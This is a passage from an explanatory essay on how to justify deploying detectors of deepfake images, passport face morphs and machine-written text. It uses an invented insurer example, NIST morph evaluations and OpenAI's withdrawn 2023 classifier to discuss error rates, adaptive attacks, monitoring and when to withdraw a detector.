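| The detector resists adaptive attacks | A failed search by skilled, independent attackers with access to the complete product, and a full account of what they tried | A better attacker may still succeed |
| Small changes don't alter a correct verdict | Certificates for the version in use, on correctly classified inputs | They cover only the stated budget |
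| The detector keeps working over time | Repeated tests on new generators and attacks, and random checks of unflagged inputs | Problems may show up only after they have done harm |

Strong evidence for one sub-claim can't make up for missing evidence for another. A detector with excellent certificates may still flag far too many genuine inputs.

Paterson and colleagues treat a proof as one more piece of evidence, which needs two justifications. The proved property has to capture what the requirement was meant to achieve, and the mathematical model has to represent the real network and its surroundings well enough. The second condition can fail when the network is moved to the device that will run it. In their example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's parameters less precisely, so they repeat the tests on that computer. A proof about the original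 parameters wouldn't automatically cover the rounded ones either.

A fraud could still succeed even if all five sub-claims were true. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) make this point in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, about calls in which someone impersonates an executive and asks for a transfer. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of the fake calls, the warning arrives before the money leaves in 80% of those cases, and employees heed 70% of the warnings that arrive in time. The detector then prevents only 53% of the frauds. Ho and colleagues propose measuring the share of frauds prevented directly, together with the share of legitimate calls that go through without unnecessary interruption.

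### An invented example: one detector, two uses

The detector and insurer in this example are invented. The detector, which looks for synthetic images, catches 95% of unaltered fakes, 60% after a transfer attack and 15% after an adaptive attack. It has certificates for 8% of the fakes, all of which it flags correctly. These figures come from the same test images, at the same threshold and perturbation budget, so the true robust detection rate lies between 8% and 15%. The detector also flags 1% of genuine photos. The insurer receives 10,000 photos of damaged cars a day, of which 100 are fake.

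If the insurer pays every claim whose photo passes, the detector is its only check against fraud. A forger who adapts the attack to this detector gets at least 85% of fakes through. If the forger submits two different fakes and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. Further proof can't make this use safe, because attacks that cut the share of fakes caught to 15% already exist. The insurer needs a much more robust detector or a second check that doesn't depend on the photo, such as an inspection of the car. Proving that a detector alone would stop 95% of fakes under any attack within the budget would require certificates for 95% of them, and this detector has certificates for only 8%.

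The insurer could instead keep all its existing checks and use the detector only to choose which photos its investigators examine. Suppose they can examine 250 a day and always recognise a fake when they do. They look at every flagged photo and use the remaining time for a random sample of the others:

| What the forgers do | Fakes flagged | Genuine photos flagged | Random checks | Fakes found per day |
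|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (no detector in use) | – | – | 250 | 2.5 |
| 80 unaltered fakes, 15 transfer attacks, 5 adaptive attacks | 86 | 99 | 65 | 86 |
| 100 adaptive attacks | 15 | 99 | 136 | 16 |
| 100 of the worst possible attacks within the budget (8% caught) | 8 | 99 | 143 | 9 |
| 100 attacks beyond the budget (none caught) | 0 | 99 | 151 | 1.5 |

The certified 8% is useful here. It is a minimum, so if the insurer's fakes resemble the test images, the investigators will find more than three times as many fakes as they would by random selection, whatever the forgers do within the budget. But forgers who go beyond the budget could make the detector worse than useless, because the investigators would waste time on 99 false alarms a day.

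The insurer still has to measure the false-positive rate on its own customers' photos and test whether its investigators recognise altered fakes. If it changes the threshold to keep its investigators fully occupied, it has to repeat the tests. Unflagged claims must also go through the same checks as before, because if the insurer starts paying them automatically to save money, the detector becomes the only check on them.

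*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) sets out a sequence of trials for security teams' AI tools, and the same sequence would suit the insurer: an offline benchmark, a replay of past incidents, a simulated attack, a trial in shadow mode and finally limited use. In shadow mode, the detector scores live photos but nobody acts on the scores. This is an easy way to measure false alarms but a poor test of resistance to adaptive attacks, since forgers have no reason to adapt to a detector that doesn't stop anything.

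### How NIST advises passport offices

A face morph is a photo that blends two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, advise agencies on putting morph detectors into operation but don't set a required error rate. A passport office should instead estimate how common morphs are among its applications, weigh missed morphs against false alarms, and work out how many flagged photos its staff can investigate each day. It might then set the detector's threshold to keep daily false alarms within that number. Published benchmarks can provide a first estimate, which the office then refines by testing in its own operations.

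In May 2026, Ngan described a leading detector that would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Nobody knows how common morphs are. If they made up one photo in 1,000, 100,000 photos would produce about 72 correct flags and 999 false alarms, so 93% of the flags would be wrong. Ngan suggested running such detectors "behind the scenes" and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. This approach suits a detector with so many false alarms because they would not make travellers miss their flights.

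The detector she described compares the suspect photo with a second, trusted photo of the traveller. Detectors that examine only the suspect photo are often very inaccurate on morphs made with software they weren't trained on, so an office with no trusted photo can't count on catching 72%.

Adding a detector can also weaken another part of the system. At an automated border gate, false alarms from a morph detector add to the face matcher's mistaken rejections. Ngan and Grother mention that an airport might compensate by making the matcher slightly less strict and accept that more impostors may get through. An assurance case for the morph detector alone would leave out this trade-off, so the main claim has to be about the whole gate.

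### OpenAI's text classifier

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a free detector of machine-written text. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The company warned against using it as a primary decision-making tool. It also said that the detector was very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters and that people could edit a text to evade it. OpenAI released it partly to find out whether imperfect detectors are useful.

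These figures could not have justified punishing students. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written. The classifier would flag 26 of them and 81 of the 900 human essays, so about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. To justify punishing every flagged student, a university would have to believe that catching one cheat was worth about three false accusations. Passing would also be weak evidence that a student wrote the essay, because 8.3% of the unflagged essays would be machine-written, compared with 10% of all the essays.

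The same error rates could have justified a more modest use. A forum moderator who has time to check 107 of 1,000 posts would find 26 machine-written ones by checking the flagged posts, but only about 11 by choosing posts at random. This assumes that the posts resemble the challenge set and that the moderator has some other way to recognise a machine-written post, such as the account's history.

On 20 July 2023, OpenAI withdrew the classifier "due to its low rate of accuracy". The notice gave no new error rates, so an outsider can't tell whether the classifier had got worse or OpenAI had decided that the original figures were not good enough after all. If OpenAI had said in January what error rates would lead it to withdraw the classifier, outsiders would know which of these happened.

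Universities had meanwhile adopted such tools on a large scale. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that Turnitin, which sells its own detector, had announced that it had checked 65 million essays in three months. At that volume, even a detector with an FPR of 1% could wrongly flag up to 650,000 essays.

### Keeping an approval valid

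An approval should last only as long as its assumptions hold. For many detectors, only the operator decides what must be done to keep those assumptions true, but US federal agencies have had outside rules. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace the history of two memos, one from the Biden administration and one from the Trump administration, that set the minimum risk management practices agencies must have in place before using AI.

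Limits on queries make it harder to develop an attack by trial and error, because even an efficient attack can need far more queries than an honest customer makes. The invented insurer could allow three photos per claim and never reveal the detector's score. This might push forgers from the adaptive attack, where the detector catches 15% of fakes, to the transfer attack, where it catches 60%. The limits would work only if forgers could neither get a copy of the detector nor spread their queries over many accounts, and the insurer would need evidence of both.

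Human review works best when the reviewer has information that the detector did not. Ngan and Grother suggest checking the file's metadata, comparing the suspect photo with earlier photos of the same applicant and, if necessary, taking a new one at a trusted site. A student who appeals against a flag could show drafts of the essay. It also helps if the detector's output shows what triggered the flag, because people can't contest a flag when all they are given is a score. Interpretability is one of the four pillars of the framework for judging deepfake detectors in *Além do Desempenho* (Lopes, Laroca and Grégio, 2026), along with transferability, robustness and efficiency.

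To handle appeals and reconstruct attacks, the operator has to log each score, the threshold, the detector's version and the result of any review. These logs can contain private data. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, participants ask how to review logs without invading users' privacy. The operator should therefore decide in advance what to keep and for how long.

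New generators, new attacks and changes to the detector or its software should all trigger a retest. NIST's morph evaluation, for example, recently added morphs from two diffusion-based methods. But an operator can't look up how often to test between these events. Rao and colleagues list the best timing of monitoring as an open question and found no trusted standards for monitoring methods. The requirements can also turn out to be incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe a new hazard found during clinical use of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, which could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

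A threshold for withdrawal has to be a number that the operator can observe. The invented insurer can't observe how many fakes its detector misses, but it can count the fakes found in random checks of unflagged photos. With the usual mix of forgers, it would find about 0.7 a week. If all of them switched to adaptive attacks, it would find about eight. If the insurer retested the detector after finding four in one week, it would retest unnecessarily about once in four years and would catch the switch within a week 96% of the time. The number of confirmed fakes among flagged photos is less informative, because it would drop from 86 a day to 15 after the switch but would also drop if fraud became rarer.

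Withdrawing the detector needs a different rule, because even after the switch the investigators would find 16 fakes a day with it and 2.5 without it. The insurer could withdraw the detector when flagged photos no longer contain a clearly higher share of fakes than randomly chosen ones. It could also suspend the detector when false alarms alone fill the investigators' 250 places, which would happen at an FPR of about 2.5%. Paterson and colleagues add that the wider system needs a way to recover when a component fails its requirements, such as an alternative component or another mode of operation; the insurer can go back to choosing photos at random.

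### Is a weak detector better than none?

Few detectors today are likely to meet all of these requirements, so insisting on them could leave people with no detector while forgers keep working. OpenAI was right to ask whether an imperfect tool can be useful.

How much evidence is enough depends on the best alternative to the detector, which may be better than doing nothing. The insurer's alternative was random selection, and a detector that caught only 15% of fakes under adaptive attack still beat it easily. The evidence only has to be strong enough to support the claim being made, and "better than random selection" is a much weaker claim than "stops fraud". A strict standard for claiming that a detector stops fraud therefore need not prevent anyone from using one that is only claimed to beat random selection.

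In other cases, the best alternative is a check that does not involve a detector. Ngan and Grother note that trusted photo capture, for instance by an official at a passport office, greatly reduces the threat from morphs. Ho and colleagues describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the recipient asked about something the real executive would know. They also mention a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan who withdrew when the employer required attendance in person. These checks don't get weaker as deepfakes become more realistic, but they require time and travel, and a platform with millions of uploads can't telephone every user.

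According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), current best practice is defence in depth, which combines forensic detectors with other safeguards where it is practical to use both. This helps only if the other safeguards stay in place. An airport that installs a morph detector and relaxes its face matcher may become less secure against ordinary impostors, even if the detector works as tested.
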